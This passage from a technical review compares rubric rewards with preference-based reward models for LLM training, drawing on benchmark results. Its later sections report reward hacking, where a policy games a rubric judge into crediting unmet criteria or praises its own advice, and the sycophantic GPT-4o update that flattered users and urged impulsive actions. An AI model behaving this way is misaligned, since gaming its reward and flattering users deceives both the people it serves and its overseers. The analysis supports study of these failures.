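| No further training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
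| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B model, no checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B model with checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The IFEval column gives the share of prompts on which the policy followed every rule, as checked by a program under the strict standard. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether answers satisfy lists of constraints. The remaining two compare answers.

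Training with checklists gave the highest scores on all three constraint benchmarks, though the lead on InFoBench was narrow and the IFEval score wasn't any real improvement over the starting model's. Training with Skywork did so on both comparison benchmarks, by half a point on Arena-Hard and by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, or 4.4 after a correction for length. So each kind of signal tended to do best on the benchmarks that most resembled it. The claim that "checklists are better than reward models" fits the results for constrained instructions but not those for general chat.

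The baselines were not matched with the checklists either, because both reward models were ready-made and trained on other data. Wang and colleagues class ArmoRM as a regression model, which learns from ratings, so only Skywork represents preference data in the usual sense. Skywork may also have had an advantage on the comparison benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues point out that its training data includes judgements by GPT-4, and GPT-4-family models commonly judge both benchmarks.

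The last two rows of the table give the cleanest comparison, because the same 72B model labelled the pairs in both. When it labelled them with a checklist, the policy scored 5.0 points higher on FollowBench, 3.6 higher on Arena-Hard and 7.4 higher on AlpacaEval. Programs explain only part of this gain, because checklists without them still reached 73.8 on FollowBench. Criteria therefore helped even on tests graded by an overall choice, at least compared with having the judge score each answer without guidance. But the judge never compared the two answers directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would have worked as well.

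In one example, the policy was asked to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish and produced one good translation and one string of nonsense in several scripts. The 72B model gave both responses 100 out of 100 without a checklist, but with the checklist it gave the good translation 95.2 and the nonsense 0.

The other prompt asked for a sentence containing the word "dense". Two correct sentences received almost equal checklist scores, 97.3 and 96.6, but Skywork gave them 33.1 and 8.0. Viswanathan and colleagues treat the large gap in Skywork's scores as oversensitivity. It could equally reflect a preference that the checklist can't capture, like the expert's preference for client reply B over A. People would have to judge the two sentences to determine which explanation is right.

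The quality of the checklists mattered too. When the 72B model wrote checklists from the instruction alone, without seeing possible failures, the FollowBench score fell from 75.3 to 72.8.

### RubricHub: stronger rubrics and stronger teachers

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, tried to improve the rubrics themselves and released about 110,000 of them, covering science, medicine, writing, chat and instruction following. A model writes criteria using a reference answer and a set of principles for good rubrics. Li and colleagues repeat this with several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and merge the results. A model then examines two of the best answers and adds criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones. It might replace "Is the code correct?" with checks of how the program handles an unusual input and how fast it runs.

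These harder criteria are meant to prevent ties at full marks. Even the large model Qwen3-235B averaged only about 0.6 out of 1 on the finished rubrics. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) has the same aim and repeatedly refines rubrics to separate the best answers.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two stages. For the first stage, GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring answer if it passed a threshold. The model then learned to imitate about 30,000 of the kept answers. In the second stage, the researchers ran reinforcement learning with rubric rewards separately for each domain.

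| | HealthBench | Arena-Hard V2 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.8 | 5.2 | 38.8 |
| Qwen's own post-trained version | 46.7 | 21.0 | 51.1 |
| Imitation only | 44.4 | 34.9 | 45.8 |
| Rubric rewards only | 66.2 | 65.6 | 58.4 |
| Imitation, then rubric rewards | 69.3 | 74.4 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5 | 67.2 | 72.5 | 85.7 |

The rise on Arena-Hard V2 from 5.2 to 74.4 is so large partly because it starts from a base model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Qwen's own post-trained version, the fairer starting point, scored 21.0. The policy's win over GPT-5 on HealthBench depended on imitating GPT-5.1's answers. Without that, it scored 66.2, just below GPT-5. The top scores in different columns come from separately trained specialists, while GPT-5 is a single general model that does far better on GPQA-Diamond.

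Even so, rubric rewards alone raised the Arena-Hard V2 score to 65.6, with no imitation of GPT-5.1. Arena-Hard V2 compares whole answers, so benefits from rubric training can carry over to a preference benchmark. But the study has no baseline trained on preferences with the same prompts and policy, so it can't show that rubrics were necessary for the improvement, or that they worked better than comparisons labelled by GPT-5.1 would have.

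One experiment changed only the rubrics. Li and colleagues trained the same 14B policy on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, once with the original rubrics and once with new ones from the RubricHub process. The new rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. This 14.4-point gain is much larger than the differences Gunjal and colleagues found between rubric writers, but RubricHub changed the writers, the method and the number of criteria at once. In another ablation, rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote alone with a simple prompt gave 60.9 and the full process gave 66.2, so a strong writer may account for much of the improvement.

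The judge also mattered. The policy reached 60.3 on HealthBench with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge and 66.2 with gpt-oss-120B. Lin had found that cheaper judges graded exam answers about as consistently as more expensive ones, but RubricHub suggests that this doesn't necessarily make them equally good for training. Negative criteria were also hard to judge. Including them lowered the score from 66.2 to 63.2, although HealthBench itself deducts points for faults.

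### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to a matched comparison, though its ratings are not based on rubrics written for each prompt. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had annotators rate each of two answers to a prompt on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotators then said which answer they preferred, by how much (slightly better, better or much better), and why. They could not declare a tie but could reject both answers as invalid.

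Three to five annotators judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much or had no clear overall preference, which left 7,118 pairs. Before this filtering, the preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

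Those ties help explain why Wang and colleagues found early on that ratings converted into preferences, by taking the difference between scores, were "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley–Terry models. A pair with equal ratings has no winner for the model to learn from. They also suspect that annotators approach the task differently when they rate answers one at a time. They don't give detailed results for the converted data, so this finding is weaker evidence than their main experiments.

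In those experiments, the researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A regression model learns to predict the rating of a single answer, and training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the annotators' score. A Bradley–Terry model learns from the pairs instead. The most successful version also uses the strength of each preference:

loss = −m log σ(r₁ − r₂)

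Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A strong preference therefore counts three times as much as a slight one.

Wang and colleagues tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one answer labelled better than another.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
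| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, direction only | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Regression, then Bradley–Terry, direction only | 92.7% |
| Regression, then Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength | 93.7% |

Ratings did as well as preferences on RewardBench, even though it is a preference test. The researchers trained the best model first to predict ratings and then on the preferences. They then extrapolated the change in the model's weights, which raised its score to 94.1%. They conclude that the two kinds of annotation contain complementary information.

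The table supports a narrower version of that claim. Adding choices that recorded only which answer was better lowered the regression model's score from 93.0% to 92.7%, so on this test they didn't improve on the ratings alone. The gain appeared when each choice also recorded how much better the winner was, which fits the theoretical point that a ranking alone omits the size of a difference. But the gain is only 0.7 points, and sampling error on a test of this size is roughly half a point for each score. Part of the gain might come from having more annotations of any kind. A finer rating scale might also have separated some of the tied answers without any comparisons.

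A model trained to write out an annotator's justification before naming the better answer reached 88.1% accuracy, while a model trained to name only the winner reached 90.0%. Attaching an explanation to a preference therefore doesn't automatically make it better training data. Reasons may still be useful, since the dataset was small and annotators wrote them in free form.

### How much depends on the algorithm

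Wang and colleagues then trained policies, and the choice of algorithm mattered far more than the choice between ratings and preferences had for the reward models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 55.7 on Arena-Hard before this training. Three versions of DPO, which learned directly from the preference pairs, lowered its score to between 52.6 and 52.9. REINFORCE, which has the policy write new answers during training and reinforces those with high rewards, brought the score to 85.0 with the combined reward model. PPO, which also trains on new answers from the policy, reached only 58.6 with the same reward model.

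A researcher who compared GRPO on rubrics with DPO on preferences could therefore find a large advantage for rubrics that was mostly due to the algorithm. Viswanathan and colleagues avoided this by using DPO for every labeller. But their results may not show how well checklists or reward models would work in online training, where the policy's answers change as it learns.

Both rubric data and preference data have produced large gains on Arena-Hard. RubricHub improved results on V2 with rubrics, while the earlier REINFORCE result used preferences and ratings to make a large gain on an earlier version of the benchmark, with fewer than 7,000 training pairs. The scores can't be compared directly because the policies and benchmark versions differ.

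### Training on both, and the missing equal-cost test

In October 2026, Ban, Hsu and colleagues combined preference and rubric rewards for image generators in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 5 million votes between images. For 10,000 training prompts, they had models write about 182,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contained what the user had asked for, and 26,000 about unwanted additions. Averaging the rewards worked poorly, so they put them on a common scale and cancelled any positive preference reward when a separate check found a known exploit.

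Voters on the Arena leaderboard preferred the further-trained models to the originals. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points, which corresponds to beating the original about 60% of the time. Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points, or a win rate of about 53%, with a margin of error of 13 points on the new score. Ban and colleagues conclude that preference learning and rubrics "are not competing approaches". But the leaderboard only compares the combined recipe with no further training, so its scores can't show how much each reward contributed. The company that runs Arena also employs the researchers and supplied the votes for the reward model, so this is another case of training and testing on the same kind of judgement.

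The budgets were also very unequal, with millions of human votes on one side and model-written questions on the other. A search of 2026 papers found no training run that gives rubrics and preferences the same annotation budget. Yang and colleagues say direct comparisons are lacking in expert fields because few datasets contain both kinds of judgement from the same experts on the same tasks. According to *MetaRubric*, many research groups have also not released the training code needed for matched experiments.

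To compare the two kinds of data at equal expert time, researchers would first have to decide whether to count the time spent scoring answers or writing rubrics. At the median times in *JudgmentBench*, 100 hours of lawyers' work would produce about 3,100 comparisons or 1,270 rubric scores. But in the rubric experiments above, nobody scored the training answers by hand. Experts would more likely spend the 100 hours writing rubrics, which a model judge could then apply to any number of answers. *JudgmentBench* did not measure how long rubrics take to write.

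Annotators can also make preference data more informative in little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. The marked passages let the researchers build about ten training pairs from each comparison instead of one. A fair test against rubric data would have to allow such improvements to preference data, just as RubricHub's process improved on a simple rubric prompt.

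## Turning one kind of data into the other

Converting one kind of data into the other is a more direct test of whether either is a patch on the other than comparing trained policies. Researchers have built converters in both directions, but most turn preferences into rubrics.

### Describing a reward model in words

OpenAI's ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) starts from a trained reward model and searches for a written rubric that leads an ordinary model judge to the same preferences. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* as a way to find out which qualities a reward model has learned to reward.

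For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability that the first is better, and the judge gives its own probability with the rubric in view. ARGO looks for the rubric that brings the two closest together on average:

minimise over rubrics: E[ KL( P_reward model(y₁ beats y₂), P_judge(y₁ beats y₂ | rubric) ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Suppose the reward model gives the first answer a 73% chance of winning. The divergence is 0.11 if the judge assigns 50% and 0.12 if it assigns 90%. A good rubric therefore has to reproduce how close each comparison is as well as which answer wins.

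ARGO finds the rubric by using reinforcement learning to train a policy that writes rubrics instead of answers. In each round, the policy writes a batch of candidate rubrics, and a fixed judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs. A candidate's reward is its agreement with the reward model. The algorithm then makes the policy more likely to write highly rewarded rubrics, and ARGO rewrites the policy's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

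Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on two reward models, one trained on preferences from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. In the rubric for ordinary users, relevance and concrete output, such as code or lists, ranked above accuracy, and concrete output counted in an answer's favor even with minor errors. The rubric also included a preference for answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident. Training hard on that preference could produce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

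The experts' rubric favoured direct answers with few extras, factual accuracy and short refusals. It also had oddities, such as tolerating a reply in the wrong language if it read naturally. The two groups judged different prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't come entirely from their tastes.

A third reward model, trained on people's judgements of how web pages look, yielded a rubric that ranked content, layout and typography above whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model gave a page with broken buttons the higher score because of its layout. A separate check that buttons work would catch that fault, so a rubric could fix this defect in the preference data.

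The experts' rubrics also changed form during the search. Early ones had strict gates, such as capping the overall score at 3 for an invented citation. Later ones used weights, such as 30% for doing the task. After about 600 steps, accuracy had risen, but most gates and weights had disappeared and the judge decided how to combine the criteria. ARGO had expressed the preferences in words, but not as the weighted checklist that usually supplies a rubric reward.

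### What 76% agreement means

For ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices, making the pattern easier for a rubric to capture.

But they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model, and the appendix that reports these two figures gives no other definition. By that definition, only the first set of rubrics was tested on the same kind of label it was trained on. The 76% figure also doesn't mean that a rubric predicts 76% of people's choices. For example, if the reward model matched people on 75% of pairs and its disagreements with the rubric were unrelated to its mistakes, the rubric would match people on only 63%.

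The makeup of the other 24% matters for the patch claim. Inconsistent human choices can't directly explain it, because a fixed reward model always scores the same pair the same way. Some of it may still be harmless, since reversing a 51–49 verdict counts as a full miss for accuracy, although the KL objective hardly penalises it, and the judge's verdicts may vary between attempts.

Another part of the disagreement probably comes from using one rubric for a whole domain. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that a single rubric can be too coarse when a domain mixes, for example, sales reports with legal documents. Only disagreement that remained after each prompt had its own criteria would be evidence of taste that is hard to write down. Breaking down the disagreements by the reward model's confidence would help separate these explanations, but Sodhi and colleagues don't do this.

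### One rubric for each prompt

In three related methods, the criteria are specific to each prompt instead. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a model a prompt and two answers, tell it which answer was preferred, and ask it what separates the two. The model writes a rubric of hard rules, taken from explicit requirements in the prompt, and principles, covering qualities such as sound reasoning. It then uses the rubric to predict the preference, and the researchers discard the rubric if the prediction is wrong.

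This filter makes the dataset cleaner but removes every preference that the rubric fails to explain, so the remaining rubrics can't show what share of preferences a rubric can capture. Many of the labels also came from models or programs rather than people. For example, two reward models ranked the answers to the science and medical questions.

Liu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to imitate this data, one to write rubrics and one to judge with them. One test prompt asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other trained judges chose a longer, more colourful answer that broke the limit. The rubric listed the limit as a hard rule, and the rubric judge chose the answer that kept to it.

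Rubric-ARM, the method in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trains two models by reinforcement learning from preference labels. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other, the judge, compares two answers under that rubric. Both earn a reward when the judge's verdict matches the label, so a rubric counts as good if it leads the judge to the recorded preference. Training alternates between the models because changing both at once makes learning unstable.

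The table gives average accuracy over ten sets of tests that ask a judge to identify the better answer.

| Rubric writer and judge, both Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompted, no further training | 58.9% |
| Trained by imitation on OpenRubrics | 70.1% |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8% |
| Rubric-ARM, training the rubric writer before the judge | 72.4% |
| Rubric-ARM, without a reward for checking every criterion | 72.6% |
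| Rubric-ARM, majority of five judgements | 76.2% |

Preference labels clearly helped the models write and apply rubrics. Both ablations did worst on precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to about 25%. But neither ablation removed the rubric, so the table can't show whether the same labels would have trained a judge just as well without a rubric.

*RUBRIC-ARROW* includes some evidence on that question, from two commercial models it reports for reference. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% on the same tests when it compared answers directly, and 71.3% when it used rubrics from GPT-4.1-Mini. Almost half of the gain came from precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. The rubrics added only 1.1 points on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and lowered accuracy on easy chat questions by 10 points. How much a converted rubric helps thus depends heavily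 on whether the preference is based on a requirement that someone can state.

When the same two models scored each answer separately against the rubric, the average fell to 42.1%. This is below chance, probably in part because ties count as failures. *RUBRIC-ARROW* aims to train a judge that can score answers separately, so that GRPO can use the scores directly.

The method replaces each yes-or-no verdict with a margin, the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false", which makes exact ties rare. It trains the judge on preference pairs, although these contain no score for either answer. The judge scores each answer several times. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward if it is above the rejected answer's average, and a score for the rejected answer earns one if it is below the preferred answer's average.

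Comparing a score with an average of several scores makes this signal more reliable. Suppose the true gap between the two answers' scores equals the standard deviation of the judge's random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution. One answer's score then falls on the correct side of a single score for the other answer 76% of the time, and on the correct side of an average of four such scores 81% of the time. *RUBRIC-ARROW* reports a 3.0% improvement over strong baselines, but the method doesn't rely on preferences alone, because GPT-5-mini labelled the data for an initial round of imitation.

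### The same answers as scores and as criteria

Two other projects came closer to isolating the effect of conversion by training a Bradley–Terry model alongside a judge that uses explicit criteria. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, used a reward rule much like the one just described. Their model writes specific criteria for each prompt, adds them to a general list for the type of task, and rates each answer on its own. They also trained a Bradley–Terry model on the same preference pairs.

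*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with richer data than preferences. People wrote paragraphs explaining what was good or bad about an answer. DeepSeek V3 turned these comments into principles with a yes-or-no verdict, such as "code readability: no", and had to cite the words that supported each one. A reward model then learned to predict whether an answer satisfied a given principle. The project's Bradley–Terry model learned from preferences over the same prompts and answers.

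Both projects used RM-Bench, a test of reward models that presents answers in different styles and at three levels of difficulty.

| | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaTaRM study: Bradley–Terry, 8B | 84.6% | 56.2% | 70.3% |
| PaTaRM study: rubric judge, 8B | 82.8% | 74.7% | 78.7% |
| RLBFF study: Bradley–Terry | 89.2% | 64.2% | 78.5% |
| RLBFF study: yes-or-no principles | 85.5% | 80.5% | 83.6% |

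In both studies, the Bradley–Terry model did slightly better on easy pairs and far worse on hard ones. This is probably because it learned features, such as an elaborate style, that usually go with the preferred answer but mislead in hard cases. Explicit criteria seem to have reduced this problem.

The advantage didn't extend to every test. On RewardBench, Jian and colleagues' Bradley–Terry model scored 86.3% and their rubric judge 84.3%. The gap was widest on ordinary chat, where they scored 96.4% and 87.7%. The rubric judge also writes out its reasoning before giving a score, so part of its success on hard pairs may come from the reasoning rather than the criteria. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 71.0% on RM-Bench when asked to explain and rate an answer.

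Wang and colleagues also gave their model the principle that best described each category of test. When they instead used accuracy of information as the principle for every category, the model's RM-Bench score fell only from 83.6% to 81.9%. Its score on JudgeBench, which mainly tests correctness, fell from 76.3% to 70.9%, compared with 68.9% for the Bradley–Terry model. Most of the JudgeBench lead therefore depended on a person choosing the right principle at test time. Being able to make that choice is an advantage of written criteria.

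Their conversion also discarded most of what people had written. The initial extraction produced about 1.2 million principles. The researchers removed those without support in the comments, those that an answer only partly satisfied, and those that didn't closely match a principle from every other annotator. About 100,000 remained, or 8%. The last filter accounted for most of the removals. It removes careless remarks, but also well-considered opinions that only one annotator held.

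Wang and colleagues tried both a looser and a tighter standard for matching principles, and each lowered the scores on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. In a small check of the final principles, the majority of three people agreed with the extracted verdict 88.9% of the time. In HelpSteer2-Preference, training a judge to write out annotators' reasons had lowered its accuracy. The newer result suggests that reasons are more useful when they are reduced to short criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't.

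A rubric trained from preferences can contain a good deal that was never in the preferences. In another experiment, Jian and colleagues flipped some preference labels at random before training. With 10–20% flipped, the rubric judge's best RewardBench score rose slightly above its score with clean labels, while the Bradley–Terry model's fell. With half flipped, the labels carry no information about which answer people preferred, and the Bradley–Terry model dropped to chance. The rubric judge's accuracy fell at first and then recovered for a while. The recovery must have come from what the language model had learned about good answers before this training.

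### Adding criteria during training

These converters start from a stored set of preferences, whereas Rezaei and colleagues' OnlineRubrics starts from a rubric and uses comparisons to extend it while the policy trains. Their motivating example is a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that says this and adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, but so does one that adds an irrelevant fact about acids.

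At each training step, the method samples eight answers to a prompt from the current policy and eight from a control model, which is either the original policy or the policy from the previous step. It pairs the answers and asks o3-mini to list differences the rubric doesn't cover and turn the useful ones into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, about eight new criteria remain. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the answers on both the old and new criteria, and GRPO updates the policy.

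Rezaei and colleagues motivate the design with a short proof. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some in the rubric and some missing from it. The error in the direction of each training step is then at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. If two criteria are missing, with weights of 2 and 1, adding the first to the rubric cuts this bound by two-thirds, though the actual error may shrink by less. The proof relies on the assumption that a complete rubric exists, which people who think the two kinds of data are distinct would dispute.

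Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on human-written rubrics, which averaged 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for expert ones. The table shows the version that used the previous policy as the control.

| Rubric used in training | Held-out human rubrics, general | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rubric only | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
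| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Rezaei and colleagues report a gain of up to 8% over fixed rubrics, based on AlpacaEval. Adjusting for answer length cuts that gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, so much of it is associated with longer answers. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is about four questions out of 198. The benefit is clearer on Arena-Hard, at 4.1 points.

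It is also uncertain how much comparing answers contributed. On held-out human rubrics, criteria drawn from single answers achieved most of the gain. Criteria from pairs did much better on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but both benchmarks judge answers by comparison. The single answers also came only from the original policy, whereas each pair included an answer from the current one. Some of the difference may therefore arise because the criteria from pairs reflect the policy's latest mistakes. One such mistake in rubric training is self-praise, where an answer describes its own advice as the most relevant.

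OnlineRubrics is still the clearest case of using comparison to repair rubrics, but it doesn't use preference data, because nobody records which answer is better. Client replies A and B, for example, tied at 7/7. A model comparing them could easily detect that B opens with the new delivery date and A with an apology, which would show that the rubric is missing a criterion. But only the expert's ranking shows which opening the criterion should reward, and without it the model might reward the wrong one.

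### From rubric scores to preference pairs

The reverse conversion, from rubric scores to preference pairs, follows the rule from Xie and colleagues that the answer with the higher rubric total is the preferred one. DPO requires such pairs because it can't take a score. *RUBRIC-ARROW* scores several answers to each prompt and pairs the highest with the lowest. Viswanathan and colleagues similarly kept only pairs whose answers differed widely on at least one checklist item.

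The client rubric yields two such pairs, A over C and B over C, without the totals or the reasons C lost. A policy trained on B over C learns to write more like B in every way the two differ. If B is also longer, training may encourage length, although the rubric has no criterion for it. Turning a rubric into pairs can therefore reintroduce the vagueness that rubrics were supposed to remove.

When two answers tie, the conversion produces no preference. Developers usually drop the pair, but they can use a finer score instead. Suppose the judge in *RUBRIC-ARROW* is certain about everything except the apologies, and assigns a 99% probability that A apologises and an 80% probability that B does. The margins are 0.98 and 0.60, and the weighted scores are about 0.997 for A and 0.943 for B. The finer score breaks the tie in favour of A, although the expert preferred B, because it reflects only how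 sure the judge is that each answer meets the listed criteria, not the opening sentence that decided the expert's preference.

Keeping only pairs with a large score gap makes the labels more reliable but removes those with close scores, which become more common as the policy improves and its answers become more alike. The loss of tied pairs was also a likely reason for HelpSteer2-Preference's weak results with converted ratings.

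Rubric-ARM's judge uses the rubric to compare two answers directly instead of totalling a score for each. Rubric-ARM keeps a pair for DPO only if the verdict is the same whichever answer comes first. Training on these pairs raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's Arena-Hard score to 57.8, higher than with any labeller that Viswanathan and colleagues had tested. The stored label still doesn't record the criteria, but an answer can win for being better on a criterion that both answers meet.

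The same judge can also supply rewards during online training by comparing each new answer with the policy's default answer twice, once in each order. An answer earns 1 for winning both times, 0.5 for winning once and 0 for losing both. Training with these rewards raised the policy's average score on instruction-following and chat benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4, while training with RM-R1, a reasoning judge trained on other data, raised it to 52.3. The policy improved even though some information was lost both in turning preferences into rubrics and in using those rubrics to produce new preferences.

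### Raw material or lossy summary

On one reading of this work, preference data would remain necessary, but mainly for producing rubrics. Companies already hold millions of comparisons, and Rubric-ARM improved substantially on a system trained by imitation using only labels of this kind. A finished rubric is also easier to inspect and correct than a reward model.

On the other reading, a rubric is an incomplete summary. ARGO's rubrics disagree with the reward model on about a quarter of pairs, and OpenRubrics discards preferences that its rubrics can't explain. The loss may be greatest in matters of taste. Rubric-ARM predicted 63.2% of preferences on WritingPreferenceBench, which covers creative writing, compared with 89.4% on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions.

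That low figure is weaker evidence that rubrics miss taste than it seems, because taste may just be hard to predict. Ordinary reward models did worse, with two versions of Skywork scoring 53.1% and 46.8%, close to guessing. None of these models had trained on that kind of writing, and people may disagree so much about stories that no method could score far above 63%.

Both readings also assume that the goal is a faithful copy. A rubric that matched ordinary users perfectly would reproduce their tolerance for confident errors. If a developer deleted the line that expresses this tolerance, the rubric would be a worse summary of users' preferences but possibly a better reward. Deciding to delete it takes a judgement about what the model ought to do, which the users' preferences don't contain. Sodhi and colleagues have not yet trained a policy on an edited rubric and measured how its behaviour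 changes, so it is unknown whether such edits work.

The conversions so far therefore don't show that either record makes the other redundant. Preferences can train useful rubrics, but some of the knowledge in those rubrics comes from the language model that writes them, and the filters remove some of what people said. To measure how much is lost, researchers would need to have the same people judge the same pairs twice, train a rubric judge and a Bradley–Terry model on one set of judgements, and test both on the other. If the rubric judge predicted people's second choices as well as their own first choices did, a preference record would add nothing on that task.

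## What happens when a model is optimised hard against each reward

A rubric or reward model that matches human judgements of a policy's answers at one point in training may no longer match them a thousand steps later. Training favours whatever scores well, so a scoring mistake that affects one answer in a hundred at first can end up shaping most of them. This over-optimisation happens with both kinds of reward, but the policy exploits different faults in each.

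### Reward models trained on preferences

Measuring over-optimisation requires true scores for a very large number of answers, which would be expensive to collect from people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model and tracked the gold model's score.

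The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When the policy wrote n answers and the smaller model picked the best, the gold score followed a simple formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original, α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the gain disappears. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets, so the decline is slower. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

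Inconsistent labelling can't explain the decline, because the gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher. Ordinary random error in the smaller model wouldn't explain it either. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, picking high-scoring answers would still raise the gold score, though by less than the smaller model predicted. The decline suggests that some flaws raise an answer's score because the smaller model has not learned to recognise them as flaws.

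*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods produce the same curve, and that correcting for answer length did not remove it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a newer formula that fits such curves closely, again with a large reward model in place of people.

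### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

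Thumbs ratings aren't preference data, so this isn't a clean case of a reward model trained on comparisons going wrong. OpenAI also describes no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much it contributed. But comparisons didn't expose the problem before launch. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it based on their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions.

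In the gold-model experiments, the smaller models had learned the gold model's preferences imperfectly, but the GPT-4o feedback may have accurately recorded what users liked at the time. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. If that is right, more feedback of the same kind would only have trained the model to match users' liking for agreement more precisely. ARGO later found that a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences similarly favoured agreement.

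OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before launch measured it. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

### Fooling the judge and satisfying the letter of the rubric

A policy can earn undeserved rubric points by getting the judge to credit criteria its answer hasn't met, or by meeting the criteria with an answer that is poor in other ways. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with either gpt-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the judging.

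Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, the whole panel rejected. With gpt-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With gpt-oss-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

In most of the mistakes, the judge credited a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. In the client example, it might mark "gives the true cause of the delay" as met by a reply that only mentions supply problems. gpt-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

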